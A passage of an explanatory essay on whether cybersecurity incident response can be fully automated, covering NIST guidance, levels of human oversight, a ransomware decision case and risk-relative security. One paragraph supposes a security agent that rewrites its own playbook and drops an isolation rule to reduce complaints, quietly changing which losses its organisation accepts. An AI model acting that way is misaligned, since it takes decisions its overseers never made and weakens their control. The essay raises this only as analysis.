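# Can cybersecurity incident response be fully automated, or must humans stay in the decision loop?

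## What incident response is and what automating it fully would mean

Incident response means finding out that someone has attacked a computer system, limiting the damage and bringing the system back into use. Some of the work is technical, such as reading logs and disconnecting machines. The rest is making decisions about law, money and how much disruption an organisation can stand. Software already does much of the technical work and makes some of the decisions. Whether it could make all of them depends on how capable it becomes and on which decisions are counted. People who argue about fully automated response often mean different things by it.

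### Events, alerts and incidents

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST SP 800-61). It defines an *event* as anything observable that involves computing equipment or services, such as a login attempt or a software update. An *adverse* event is one with a negative consequence. The term *incident* is narrower, and means an occurrence that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or that breaks or is about to break a law, a security policy or a rule on acceptable use. Because organisations write their own policies, the same act, such as a clerk copying customer records to a home laptop, can be an incident at one firm but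 not at another.

An alert is a machine-generated warning that something may be wrong, and most alerts turn out not to be incidents. There are generally so many potentially adverse events that Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to use technical tools to filter the data down to an amount people can read. Software has therefore already made a huge number of small decisions before a person sees any of the data, nearly all of them to ignore something.

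A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches for alerts, investigates them and starts the response. An organisation may staff its own, hire one from a service provider, or combine the two. Nelson and colleagues also count many others as responders: leaders who may hold the authority to shut down or rebuild a critical service, lawyers, press officers, the owners of the affected systems, and human resources if the suspect is an employee. If an outside provider does the work, they say the contract should state what it may do on the organisation's behalf, such as whether it may immediately switch off a service to contain an incident. Organisations had to decide how much of this authority to delegate long before AI agents existed.

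### From detection to recovery

The 2012 revision of the NIST guide described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Incidents were fairly rare then, and a separate team usually finished handling each one in a day or two. By 2025 incidents had become frequent and recovery often took weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues reorganized the model around the six Functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general plan for managing cyber risk.

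Three of the Functions continue whether or not there is an attack. Leaders set strategy and policy under Govern, staff work out the organisation's risks under Identify, and engineers put safeguards in place under Protect. The other three, Detect, Respond and Recover, make up the response itself. Detect covers finding and analysing possible attacks until someone declares an incident. Respond covers triage, investigation, containment (stopping the attack from spreading), eradication (removing the attacker's programs and closing the accounts and holes the attacker used) and telling the people who need to know. Recover covers restoring systems and confirming that they work. Staff pass on lessons as soon as they learn them.

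Statements of risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk an organisation chooses to accept, belong under Govern. A company could in principle automate everything from Detect to Recover and leave Govern entirely to people, though not everyone would call that full automation.

### The tools that act today

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each laptop or server, monitors it for suspicious behaviour, and can halt a program or cut the machine off from the network. Orchestration software, which vendors sell as SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), connects an organisation's security tools and runs playbooks, which are prepared sequences of response steps. An agent built on a large language model takes a task in ordinary language, plans the steps and calls other programs to carry them out.

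In *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream*, Allie Mellen, an analyst at the technology research firm Forrester, describes a playbook for a suspicious file that arrived by email and has started to run. The software isolates the computer, looks up the file's reputation on VirusTotal (a file-checking service), confirms that the file is malicious, deletes it, deletes the email from every mailbox and blocks the sender. Someone wrote each of those steps beforehand, and the playbook is useful only for cases that fit them.

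Agents are designed to lift that restriction. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM agents security duality* that older agents relied on predefined rules, while agents built on language models can adapt to different settings without extensive retraining, and can identify threats and execute security policies by themselves. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, describes systems that observe a network, model what the attacker is trying to do, and respond by changing the network's policies or deploying countermeasures. These accounts describe what designers intend, not how well the agents perform.

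### The decisions in one ransomware case

Suppose a wholesaler of medical supplies runs all its orders through one file server. At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, the EDR software on that server raises an alert that a program has rewritten three thousand files in a minute. It looks like ransomware, in which an attacker encrypts a victim's files, often after copying them, and demands payment for the key.

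Responders must determine whether suspicious activity is a real incident. Ransomware rewrites files quickly, but so does a backup job or an encryption tool that the IT department has just installed. Nelson and colleagues recommend doing a preliminary review of each report and declaring an incident only when the activity, checked against known false alarms, meets criteria that the organisation has already defined.

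If the incident is real, responders judge how serious it is. They consider how critical the server is, how losing it would affect the business, what data it holds, how far the attack has progressed, who the attacker seems to be and how hard recovery will be. Nelson and colleagues describe weighing risk and priority in this way as perhaps the most critical decision in the process. They also rank an incident's magnitude among the hardest things to determine, because a superficial search may leave the attacker active on machines that nobody checked.

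Deciding what to isolate means choosing which losses to risk. Disconnecting the server keeps the damage from spreading to other machines but also stops Monday's deliveries to hospitals. Disconnecting one laptop disrupts almost nothing but may leave the attacker free to carry on from somewhere else. How long the measure has to last also matters, because a workaround for a few hours is easier to accept than one for two weeks.

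Responders must also soon decide whether to preserve evidence or stop the attack at once. Cutting the power halts the encryption but erases the server's memory, where investigators sometimes find traces of the attacker. Some organisations steer an intruder into a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can watch what the intruder does. Nelson and colleagues consider this a viable but dangerous option, because the attacker may use the delay to gain more access, and they tell responders to talk to the legal department first. There is little reason to watch while thousands of files are disappearing, but more if the attacker is quietly copying records and nobody yet knows how they got in.

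Whom the wholesaler must notify depends on its sector, where it operates and where its customers live, and the notification laws change often. Contracts may also require it to notify partners. Nelson and colleagues want the response plan to set criteria for notifying the police and regulators, with management approving the notification and a designated person making contact.

By Monday the attacker has demanded a ransom, and the organization must decide whether to pay, which it can't determine from log files. Paying might bring the files back sooner than restoring from backups, and might keep stolen records off the internet. It also means trusting a criminal's promise, possibly breaking sanctions law, and funding the next attack.

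Deciding when to restore systems also involves a trade-off. Restoring early gets the lorries moving sooner, but if the backups contain the attacker's software, the wholesaler will have to repeat the whole response within the week. Staff should check the backups for signs of compromise before using them, fix the cause of the break-in, and bring essential services back in the right order.

Finally, someone has to decide what residual risk to accept. Nelson and colleagues say that after a highly sophisticated intrusion whose full scope was never discovered, it may be necessary to replace the hardware of every compromised system. Our wholesaler will probably instead reinstall the server, change the passwords and accept some chance that the attacker has kept a way back in.

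### Where the human stands

Engineers describe how people and machines divide the work by the person's role in the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. With a *human in the loop*, the machine may not act until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. With the *human out of the loop*, the machine acts and no one can intervene in time.

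A finer scale comes from deep-sea engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled vehicles whose operators shared the work with a computer. Engineers of the period were already letting an operator record a routine, such as taking a nut off a bolt and dropping it in a box, and replay it with one button while keeping a control stick that took command back from the computer. (That is more or less a playbook with a human on the loop.) Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation has ten levels. In a later version, which the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, sets out, they run roughly like this:

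1. The machine offers no assistance.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out an option once a person approves.
6. It allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own assessment calls for that.
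10. It acts with no human intervention.

An adviser, meaning an AI system that gathers, summarises and recommends but has no authority to act, works at levels 2 to 4. A human is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at levels 6 and 7, and out of the loop from level 8 upwards. The FAA advises designers to stop at level 4 for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk.

The scale matches the loop vocabulary only loosely, because it leaves out time. If a product set to level 6 allows thirty seconds for a veto on a Sunday when nobody is at the desk, the human is out of the loop. Level 7 has a similar weakness, because the person learns of an action only after the machine has taken it. They can re-enable a disabled account, but they can recover a wiped disk only if there is a backup.

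A level of automation also has to be specified for a particular function. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can choose a different level for each. EDR software may collect data at level 10, since no one approves each log entry, but still need a person's approval before it disconnects a server.

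The grid below applies the four functions to the wholesaler's case. Gathering and analysis share a column because the same tools tend to do both. Most entries follow what Nelson and colleagues recommend or allow, but the row on payment is based on the nature of the choice whether to pay.

| Decision | Acquiring and analysing information | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
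| Is it real? | Mostly machine | Machine for clear matches, analyst for the rest | Machine opens a ticket |
| How serious is it? | Machine estimates scope, people refine the estimate | Incident handler, using agreed risk factors | People shift staff and priorities |
| What to isolate? | Mostly machine | Preset rule for a laptop; handler or leadership for a critical server | Machine |
| Preserve evidence or stop the attack? | Machine records, people interpret | Handler, with legal advice | Machine and people |
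| Whom to notify? | People, with machine help in tracing whose data leaked | Lawyers and management | Designated person |
| Whether to pay? | People, with machine help on the state of the backups | Leadership | People |
| When to restore? | Machine checks backups, system owners say what they need first | Handler and system owners | Mostly machine |
| What residual risk to accept? | Machine scans, people write the after-action report | Leadership | No technical step |

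Machines already gather and analyse information in nearly every row, and they carry out many of the decisions. People mostly select the decisions, and the people involved become more senior as the case goes on, from a night-shift analyst to the directors. The containment row has the greatest mix of human and automated decisions. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting tools automatically quarantine malware, move a compromised computer to an isolated network or halt an infected container (a packaged application), while also letting handlers choose containment actions by hand. The automatic actions are at level 7 or higher. Contact with the police stays at level 5 or below because management has to approve it.

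### Three meanings of full automation

"Fully automated incident response" can mean three things. Automation of *actions* means no person approves individual actions. Automation of *incidents* means no person handles the incident at any point from alert to closure. Automation of *goals* means no person sets or revises what the response is for, such as whether the wholesaler would rather lose a day of deliveries or risk losing its customer records.

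A company could automate these levels out of order. It might let software recalculate every night which systems matter most, but still require an analyst to approve every action. The software would then set some of the goals without acting on its own. Four borderline cases help show the boundaries between the levels.

When antivirus software quarantines a file on a laptop without human approval and reports it afterwards, the action is automatic. If the file was the whole attack and nobody ever reads the report, the incident was automatic too, because software detected, contained and closed it. Offices have worked this way for decades, and few people object. Mistakes are usually easy to fix, since a user can restore a harmless file from quarantine, and people set the goal of keeping malware off company laptops. Software therefore already handles some small incidents from start to finish. The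 dispute is over how large and unusual an incident can be before a person must handle it.

An analyst who approves 200 prompts an hour averages at most eighteen seconds on each. She is in the loop by definition, because nothing happens until she clicks, and no action counts as automatic. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, though, the machine has taken over selecting actions and left her part of carrying them out. They warn that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it, and her job has changed from investigating to clicking. Being in the loop means that she must give permission, but she can do that without exercising judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, makes this more of a concern.

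In the third case, a playbook that someone wrote last year runs tonight. No one approves the isolation of the server at 2:11, so the action is automatic, but a human chose it a year ago for a whole class of cases at once. That decision may now be out of date. If the wholesaler moved its order system onto that server in March, a step that once caused an hour's inconvenience now stops the business. Mellen similarly warns that if a playbook automatically removes departing employees' accounts without checking that the person has really left, a chief executive could lose access to everything. The goals are not automated, because a human wrote the instructions, but a person has to keep revising them.

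An agent that rewrites its own playbook is the hardest to classify, because the classification depends on what it rewrites. If it learns to look up a file's reputation before isolating a computer, because the lookup takes a second and prevents needless interruptions, it has changed only the means. But it might also learn that complaints fall when it leaves the sales team's laptops connected, and drop the rule that isolates them. It would then have changed which losses the company accepts, without anyone there deciding to. Many changes fall between these two. Lowering the confidence required to isolate a machine from 90 to 60 per cent is a technical adjustment, but it also changes how many false interruptions the company accepts for each attack it stops early. An agent free to tune such thresholds is setting goals to some degree, even if its designers considered the tuning routine maintenance.

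### Which disputes are only about words

Vendors have made the vocabulary harder to use, chiefly with the word *autonomous*, which two Forrester posts define differently. In the first, which Comeau reported on in *Is an Autonomous SOC Possible?* (2022), Mellen takes the word to mean operating without direct human control and concludes that no SOC will ever be autonomous. The second, *Stop Trying To Take Humans Out Of Security Operations*, uses a much stricter definition, "undertaken or carried on without outside control", and calls product claims of "Fully-Automated Incident Detection, Investigation, and Remediation" inaccurate. An antivirus program that quarantines a file meets the first definition but not the second, because an administrator sets its policy and its maker sends it updates.

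Vendors also differ. Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* uses the phrase strictly, to mean a centre where everything from data collection to response happens without human intervention. Splunk's *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale* says the dream of an autonomous SOC is real, but in the same passage calls human oversight essential. Splunk's *The Dream Is Real* advertises a report on how an autonomous SOC is "within reach" beside the line "Machine-human collaboration is still the future for now." Forrester wants AI and automation to support analysts instead of replacing them. The two vendors use "autonomous" differently but recommend something similar, with many actions automated and people overseeing the incidents.

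In *The Future of Incident Response*, Schneier (2014) wrote that "You can't automate IR" because networks, attacks, regulations and organisations all differ, and because political and economic considerations often matter more than technical ones. This is compatible with NIST's advice to consider automatic containment. Schneier meant that incident response needs people, and he wanted technology to help them observe, orient themselves, decide and act faster than the attacker. Those four steps are close to the four functions described by Parasuraman and colleagues. For the deciding step, he worried less about finding the right technical answer than about knowing who had the authority to give one.

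Some of the disagreement remains even when the terms are clear. Mellen argues that each step added to a playbook narrows the range of cases it fits, that practitioners struggle to get much value from more than five or ten playbooks, and that attackers look for the gaps that fixed rules leave. This claim is about automation of incidents, and it could turn out to be false. It also concerned the tools of 2022, which followed steps that someone had written down. The point about narrow playbooks does not apply to agents that work out their own steps, though the point about attackers may. A later research note by Mellen and her colleague Rowan Curran, summarised in ReversingLabs' *Why GenAI fails at full SOC automation*, also considered generative AI and still found autonomous security decisions out of reach because of the limits of the tools then on sale. Tests of newer tools can support or overturn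 that finding. They are much less useful for settling disagreements about automation of goals, which concern which losses matter to an organisation and who is entitled to trade one against another.

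## Security as a measure relative to an organisation's risk analysis

Whether a machine could set the goals of a response depends partly on what those goals are. People who want humans to set them often start from a claim about security itself: nobody can call a system secure, or a response correct, without knowing what the organisation values and what it can afford to lose. The argument goes like this:

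1. A system is secure only with respect to certain assets, certain threats and a certain tolerable loss.
2. Organisations differ in all three.
3. So no single state of a system is secure for every organisation.
4. A response is right when it brings a system to an acceptable state at an acceptable cost. So no response is right for every organisation either.

The premises behind the two conclusions support only the claim that the right response to the same attack can differ from one organisation to another. Two hospitals with different assets, enemies and budgets may still agree that a program encrypting their patient records has to be stopped. We have to look at cases to find out how often the right response differs.

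### Secure for whom, and against what

Political scientists debated this question about nations long before it arose for computer networks. Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, complained that politicians could attach the phrase "national security" to almost any policy. He defined objective security as the absence of threats to values a nation has already acquired, and subjective security as the absence of fear that those values will be attacked. A nation can have more or less of either. More security means giving up something else people want, such as lower taxes or social benefits, and at some point the gain no longer justifies the sacrifice. Wolfers expected nations to settle at different levels of security, usually the lowest they considered adequate.

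Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, turned this into a list of questions. He reworded the definition as "a low probability of damage to acquired values", which covers dangers that nobody can deter. Building codes don't prevent earthquakes, but they make deaths from them less likely, just as backups make data loss from ransomware less likely. To specify what security means in a given case, Baldwin asks whose security it is and which values it protects. To compare policies, he also asks how much security they aim for, against which threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period.

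Baldwin wrote mainly about states but thought most of his analysis would apply at any level, down to a single person. It applies to the medical wholesaler and its file server. Disconnecting the server protects the company's files but may leave the hospitals waiting for Monday's deliveries worse off. It stops a program that encrypts files but does nothing about a clerk who has already taken a copy home. It may also cause problems over the next week, even though it makes the next hour safer.

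Baldwin argues that the value of a little more security depends on how much one already has, just as a glass of water is valuable to someone stranded in a desert but worthless to someone drowning in a lake. This is part of Baldwin's reply to the view that security comes before every other value because people can't enjoy anything else without it. The same is true of air, water and food, and prehistoric people who may have lived in caves for safety still left them to find food. Baldwin also cites an American general, Jacob Devers, who denied that security comes in degrees and held that a country is either secure or insecure. If Devers were right, an organisation would have no reason to stop spending on security until it had nothing left to spend.

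The comparison with nations doesn't always hold. Wolfers thought the cheapest protection was often to remove the other side's reasons for attacking, which isn't much help against a criminal who attacks whoever is vulnerable. But a company, like a country, pays to protect particular things for particular people.

### Breach as a departure from policy

Computer scientists' definitions lead to a similar view. Bishop's *An Overview of Computer Security*, the opening chapter of a textbook, defines a security policy as a statement of what is and is not allowed, and a mechanism as any method, tool or procedure for enforcing it. Mathematically, the policy divides a system's possible states into secure and nonsecure ones. Chalmers' *Security Policies*, a set of lecture slides based on Bishop's textbook, adds that a secure system starts in an authorised state and cannot enter an unauthorised one. A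 breach happens when a system enters an unauthorised state. Under these definitions, a system without a policy has no unauthorised states, so nobody can breach its security.

Bishop gives the example of a university laboratory that forbids students to copy each other's homework. Anna leaves her files unprotected and Bill copies them. Bill has committed a breach because the policy forbids copying, even though nothing stopped him. If someone instead looks through Anna's directory and copies nothing, the policy doesn't cover it, and Bishop says that whether it is a breach depends on the site's customs and rules and on the law. An analyst who received an alert about it could not tell from the logs alone whether it was a breach.

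Bishop also uses three sets to describe how well mechanisms fit a policy. *P* contains all possible states, *Q* the states that the policy counts as secure, and *R* the states that the mechanisms allow the system to reach. The mechanisms are secure if *R* lies entirely inside *Q*, precise if the two sets are equal, and broad if some states in *R* lie outside *Q*. Bishop says that mechanisms are broad in practice. Organisations need detection and response because their systems can reach states outside *Q*. Two companies could run identical machines with identical settings, and so have the same *P* and *R*, but a different *Q*, as with the clerk whose copying is an incident at only one of two firms.

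A policy can also be wrong. Suppose a bank's policy authorises its officers to move money between accounts, and one of them moves 100,000 dollars into his own. The policy doesn't forbid this, but any bank would call it embezzlement. Bishop uses the case to show that designers always assume the policy correctly describes what they want, and that this assumption can fail. Security is therefore measured against what the organisation is trying to protect. The written policy is its attempt to describe that, and software that follows the policy to the letter would allow the transfer.

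A cryptographic proof can show that a cipher resists a class of attacks, and formal verification can show that a program does exactly what its specification requires. These proofs are as good for a shop as for a hospital, but they have conditions. ATIS's *formal security policy model*, a glossary entry from a telecommunications standards body, describes the proof that such a model needs: if the system starts out secure and all the model's assumptions hold, every later state will be secure. Somebody has to define "secure" before the proof can begin. A cryptographic proof likewise assumes an attacker with certain powers, and it may not cover one who watches the owner type in the key.

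Bishop lists ways in which a proof about a program can fail in use. The proof may miss something about the program's environment, or the program may accept inputs that the proof ruled out. The compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, might be faulty and turn "add one" into "subtract one". Proofs are still useful because they remove whole classes of error. Bishop also describes a company that wants a computer nobody can attack over the Internet, and gets one with no network card and no modem. The design meets the specification, but whether the specification was right depends on whether the company was more worried about strangers on the Internet or its own staff, and on whether it needed email.

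### How much loss to accept

The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2024) rejects a one-size-fits-all approach because each organisation has both common and unique risks, as well as its own mission and willingness to take risks. NIST asks leaders to write down their risk appetite and risk tolerance and keep these statements current. It also lists accepting a risk as a legitimate way of handling it, alongside reducing, avoiding or transferring it, for example to an insurer.

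Risk appetite is a broad statement, according to *Risk Appetite* in NIST's online glossary, while risk tolerance sets a limit for a particular objective. A hospital board might state that it has very little appetite for interruptions to patient care, then set a tolerance that no ward may lose access to its records for more than thirty minutes. An analyst on night duty can apply the second statement much more easily. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, a NIST guide (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), gives the US government's definition of risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". By that definition, an analyst must know an organisation's objectives to identify its risks.

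Even within one company, identical data can need different protection. Bishop imagines a firm whose main office uses a salary database to print pay cheques and sends a copy to each branch every day. The branches use their copies only to suggest salaries for new employees, and the main office checks the suggestions against the original. The original needs the strongest protection available because the firm could lose a great deal of money if someone altered it, whereas it would lose nothing if someone altered a branch copy. Deciding how much to spend on keeping the salaries secret is harder, because the company's officers have to estimate the cost of lawsuits, staff changes and lost business. Bishop calls these business judgements. They also go out of date. For example, if the firm assumed that its network had no connection to the Internet, its analysis becomes inaccurate once someone connects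 a modem.

Two economists, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, put the question of how much to spend into a model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, published in 2002. Without any spending, a breach has probability *v* and does damage *D*. Spending an amount *z* lowers the probability to *S(z)*, and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm picks the *z* that makes

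(*v* − *S(z)*) × *D* − *z*

as large as possible. It should stop when one more dollar of spending would reduce the expected damage by only a dollar.

Suppose a firm faces a 40% chance of a breach that would cost it $1 million, an expected loss of $400,000, and that spending *z* dollars on security divides the probability by 1 + *z*/100,000. If the firm spends $100,000, the chance falls to 20%, and spending plus expected loss comes to $300,000. This is the lowest possible total, so the firm's best budget still leaves a 20% chance of a breach. Spending $300,000 would reduce the chance to 10% but bring the total back to $400,000, the same as if the firm had spent nothing.

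Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves and found that, for both, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Later researchers found other curves for which the best budget is higher, so I wouldn't treat 37% as a rule. More generally, a sensible firm normally stops well short of zero risk. Firms also don't know their own curve, and Bishop warns that organisations can rarely quantify their risks rigorously.

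### One alert, two right answers

The same reasoning applies to a single alert. In an invented example, a hospital and a shop use the same EDR software, which raises the same alert on a server at each. Based on past experience, there is a 5% chance that such an alert indicates ransomware. Each organisation can isolate the server or leave it connected.

Isolating the server costs an amount *C* whether or not the attack is real, and prevents a loss *L* if it is. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, the expected gain from isolating is *pL* − *C*, so isolation is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C/L*.

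| | Hospital | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of isolating (*C*) | 400,000 | 2,000 |
| Loss averted if the attack is real (*L*) | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Isolate when the probability exceeds *C/L* | 20% | 0.4% |
| Expected gain from isolating at 5% | −300,000 | +23,000 |
| Better choice | Leave connected | Isolate |

The hospital's server might run the operating theatre schedule, so disconnecting it would cancel operations, while the shop's might hold loyalty card points. A real attack would do four times as much harm to the hospital as to the shop, but isolating the server would do two hundred times as much, so the hospital, not the shop, should leave its server connected.

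A vendor's default setting of "isolate at 10%" would suit neither the shop nor the hospital. The shop would leave its server connected at 5%, when it should isolate it. If a later alert had a 15% chance of being real, the hospital would cancel operations when it should keep going. The hospital's threshold can also change. On a night with no operations scheduled, isolation might cost it only 60,000, which would lower the threshold to 3%, and the same alert would justify disconnecting the server.

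In this formula, *L* is only the loss that isolation would avert, which may be small if the attacker has already copied everything. The formula also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a certain smaller one. If losing 500,000 would bankrupt the shop, its owner's risk appetite could justify isolating the server even below 0.4%. The example also leaves out the option of waiting for someone to investigate, and it doesn't address who should set *C* and *L*.

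*A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) describes an automated planner built around this kind of trade-off at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Its example is a toy network of four machines, two of which are the attacker's targets. The defender earns 10 points for each step in which both targets are safe and loses 800 if one falls. The defender also loses 30 points for resetting one of the machines on the way to a target, and 50 for resetting everything. If we ignore the points from later steps, resetting one machine is worthwhile when it removes more than a 3.75% chance of losing a target (30 divided by 800). If the penalty for that reset were 300 points, the threshold would be 37.5%, and a planner with the same sensors and algorithm would tolerate far more suspicious activity before acting.

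Booker and Musman admit that they chose these numbers somewhat arbitrarily. In their approach, users supply the preferences that determine the trade-offs. They also favour giving the machine considerable autonomy, so someone can accept that security is relative and still want a machine to act alone. The relativity argument shows that the machine needs figures suited to the organisation, but it doesn't show that a person must supply them.

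In *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework*, Malatji (2025) applies the idea to automation, proposing to match an agent's level of autonomy to an organisation's maturity and risk appetite. The proposal is conceptual, and Malatji has not yet tested it in a live environment.

### Measures that suit nearly everyone

A security manager might object that the relativity of security hardly matters in practice, since hospitals and shops alike should install software updates, keep backups and ask for more than a password at login. NIST itself helps groups of organisations publish shared baselines, called Community Profiles, which a member can use as a starting point for its own targets.

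But organisations with different reasons and very different thresholds can still agree on a measure. For nearly all of them, backups cost little and avert a large loss, so *C/L* is tiny and well below the chance of needing them. The same goes for quarantining a file that exactly matches known malware. Organisations start to disagree when a measure is expensive or the evidence is weak, as when an uncertain alert concerns a server that runs the business. Vendors can therefore reasonably ship default responses for many routine cases, and the argument that security is relative to an organisation's risk analysis matters most for the costly ones.

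Some people make a stronger claim, that a particular measure is *necessary*, meaning that no system without it is secure. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, examined such claims in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). Refuting one would require finding a secure system that lacks the measure, but no observation can establish that a system is secure. Five years without a breach may be luck, or the attack may come tomorrow. A claim that a measure is *sufficient* is much easier to refute, because it takes only one successful attack.

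Herley worries that lists of necessary measures only get longer, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can justify removing one. Incident response rules could accumulate in the same way. After each missed attack, someone adds a rule to isolate machines sooner, and no number of months without an attack proves the rule unnecessary.

I think the way out is to make a claim that evidence could count against, such as "This rule prevents more harm than it causes at hospitals like ours." You could compare hospitals with and without the rule, count the interruptions and the losses, and find that it isn't worth keeping. Good data is hard to get, since serious incidents are rare at any one organisation and victims have reasons to keep quiet.

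### Careless organisations and other people's losses

Even if security is relative to an organisation's own risk analysis, a careless company can't make itself secure by writing a careless analysis. A risk analysis contains judgements about what matters, which are largely up to the organisation, and estimates of how likely each loss is, which can be wrong. A company that puts its yearly chance of a ransomware attack at one in a thousand, when it's really one in ten, has what Wolfers calls subjective security but lacks objective security.

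But Wolfers also wrote that nobody can measure the chance of a future attack objectively, and that judging it always involves some speculation. Two competent analysts could disagree widely about a rare kind of attack, though they would probably still agree about a company that had never tested its backups.

Other companies have policies that specify almost nothing. *Security Policies*, a paper on the University of Cambridge computer laboratory's website, says that many people misuse the term to mean "a collection of platitudes". It criticises a sample policy that tells staff to obey it but doesn't make clear what they have to do, how anyone would detect a breach or who must report one. A company with a policy like that hasn't set even a low standard that it could claim to meet.

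The harder case is a company that knows the odds but doesn't much care, because someone else will bear the loss. Suppose a leak of customer records would cost a retailer 50,000 dollars and its customers a total of two million in fraud, while protecting the records properly would cost the retailer 300,000. The retailer can leave them poorly protected without misjudging its own interests. Economists call the customers' loss an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

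The system is secure enough for the retailer but not for its customers, so Baldwin's question, "Security for whom?", has two answers here. Although the retailer writes the risk analysis, the relativity argument doesn't require us to take only the retailer's side. Wolfers held that any security policy is open to moral judgement because it sacrifices other values, and that seems at least as true when those values belong to somebody else. An organisation's risk analysis can show which response serves the organisation, but not, by itself, that the organisation was entitled to leave other people out.

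NIST partly accounts for the interests of people outside the organisation. It asks organisations to understand and consider what outside stakeholders need, and to identify the critical services that outsiders depend on. It also recognises that people can suffer embarrassment, economic loss or physical harm when organisations process their data. But it lets organisations decide how much weight to give these interests. Legal duties can make organisations account for some of these losses, for instance through fines.

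Counting other people's losses doesn't always favour a more aggressive response. Suppose the hospital's *L* of 2,000,000 covered only its own losses. If it adds the harm to patients from weeks without records, *L* might rise to 10,000,000. The threshold then falls from 20% to 4%, and the 5% alert justifies isolating the server. But isolation also harms patients, because doctors lose access to information that same night. If that raises *C* to 1,000,000, the threshold is 10%, which is above the alert's 5%, and the hospital should leave the server connected. Some boards would refuse to put a dollar value on harm to patients and would set a fixed limit instead. *When machines judge without knowing*, by Patel and Weinbaum, describes a similar tension over privacy, where a response that is too aggressive can disrupt legitimate users or collect more data than necessary, and one that is too slow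 can expose sensitive personal data.

The wholesaler has this problem with the hospitals it supplies. Its own figures may justify disconnecting the order server on a 5% chance of ransomware, even if a hospital running short of dressings may be right to wish it hadn't. Bishop notes that when two organisations work together and their policies conflict, they need to agree on a common one. If the wholesaler and the hospitals haven't done that before Sunday morning, the analyst on duty will decide using figures that cover only the wholesaler's losses.

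## Whether the goals of a response must be set by humans

The right response to an attack may depend on what an organisation values, but a machine might be able to find that out and act on it. To show that humans must set the goals, the argument needs another premise, and there are four candidates:

- The goals are the organisation's, so a machine can only serve them.
- People know things about the business that nobody has written down.
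- Any objective that someone writes down is incomplete.
- Only people have the standing to impose a loss on others.

The claim about what people know is factual and could become false as software improves, but no test of a machine's abilities could refute the claim about standing, because that claim concerns morals and law.

An invented case can test all four. At three in the morning, a hospital's security software reports that someone seems to be copying patient records from the server that doctors use to order drugs, blood tests and scans. Shutting the server down would stop the copying, but it would also put the wards on paper forms for about four hours, delaying urgent tests and making a pharmacist more likely to miss a dangerous combination of drugs. Leaving it running would protect tonight's patients but expose the records of perhaps 100,000 people.

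### Whose goals they are

A hospital exists to treat patients, and it owes them confidentiality. An agent that shut down the ordering system because its developer cared more about privacy than treatment would be pursuing the wrong goals. The response should serve the hospital's goals, but it doesn't follow that a human must work out what those goals are. A solicitor who drafts a will serves the client's goals, and often states them better than the client could.

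Patel and Weinbaum argue that language models do not understand an organisation's risk tolerance, though they offer no test of this. If they mean that a model lacks the information, the hospital can supply it. For example, the hospital can set a rule that no ward may lose the ordering system for more than thirty minutes, and software can apply that rule. If they mean that a model can't question whether the rule suits tonight's case, as a good analyst would, their claim is about ability, and a better model could prove it wrong.

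People within an organisation can disagree about its goals. The head of the hospital's emergency department wants the system left on, the privacy officer wants it off, and the finance director is worried about a fine. The hospital has no single goal until someone settles the disagreement. A machine could average the three opinions, but that would give each equal weight, and counting the department head's opinion twice might reverse the result. Whoever picks the rule for combining opinions decides whose losses matter more. Saying that the goals are the organisation's doesn't settle whether a machine may pick that rule.

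### What nobody has written down

The hospital's night manager may know that the wards used up their paper forms in last month's outage, or that ambulances from a motorway crash are ten minutes away. Security software usually has much less information. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) describes a learned defender that checks each machine on a network every five seconds for information such as the number of recent alerts and whether the machine is running. Its designers penalise it for isolating a machine with active user sessions, but an active session could mean that a doctor is ordering insulin or that someone forgot to log out.

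Most of this missing knowledge is about facts, not goals. An agent could ask the night manager or read the staff rota and the ambulance log, and the more of an organisation's records it can read, the less it will be missing. The claim therefore gives a machine a reason to consult people, but it doesn't show that those people must set the goals.

Some unwritten knowledge does concern goals. After a bad winter, for example, every senior doctor at a hospital may understand that it will not turn ambulances away again, though this is not in any policy. Somebody could write that down, but people rarely think to record such things until a case comes up that needs them.

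### How goals reach a machine

Many researchers train automated defenders with reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions in a simulated network, receives a number called the reward after each step, and learns whatever behaviour brings the highest total. Its designers express everything they want from it through that number. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, say they know of no defender in production that learned its responses this way, so the evidence about rewards comes mostly from simulators and small testbeds.

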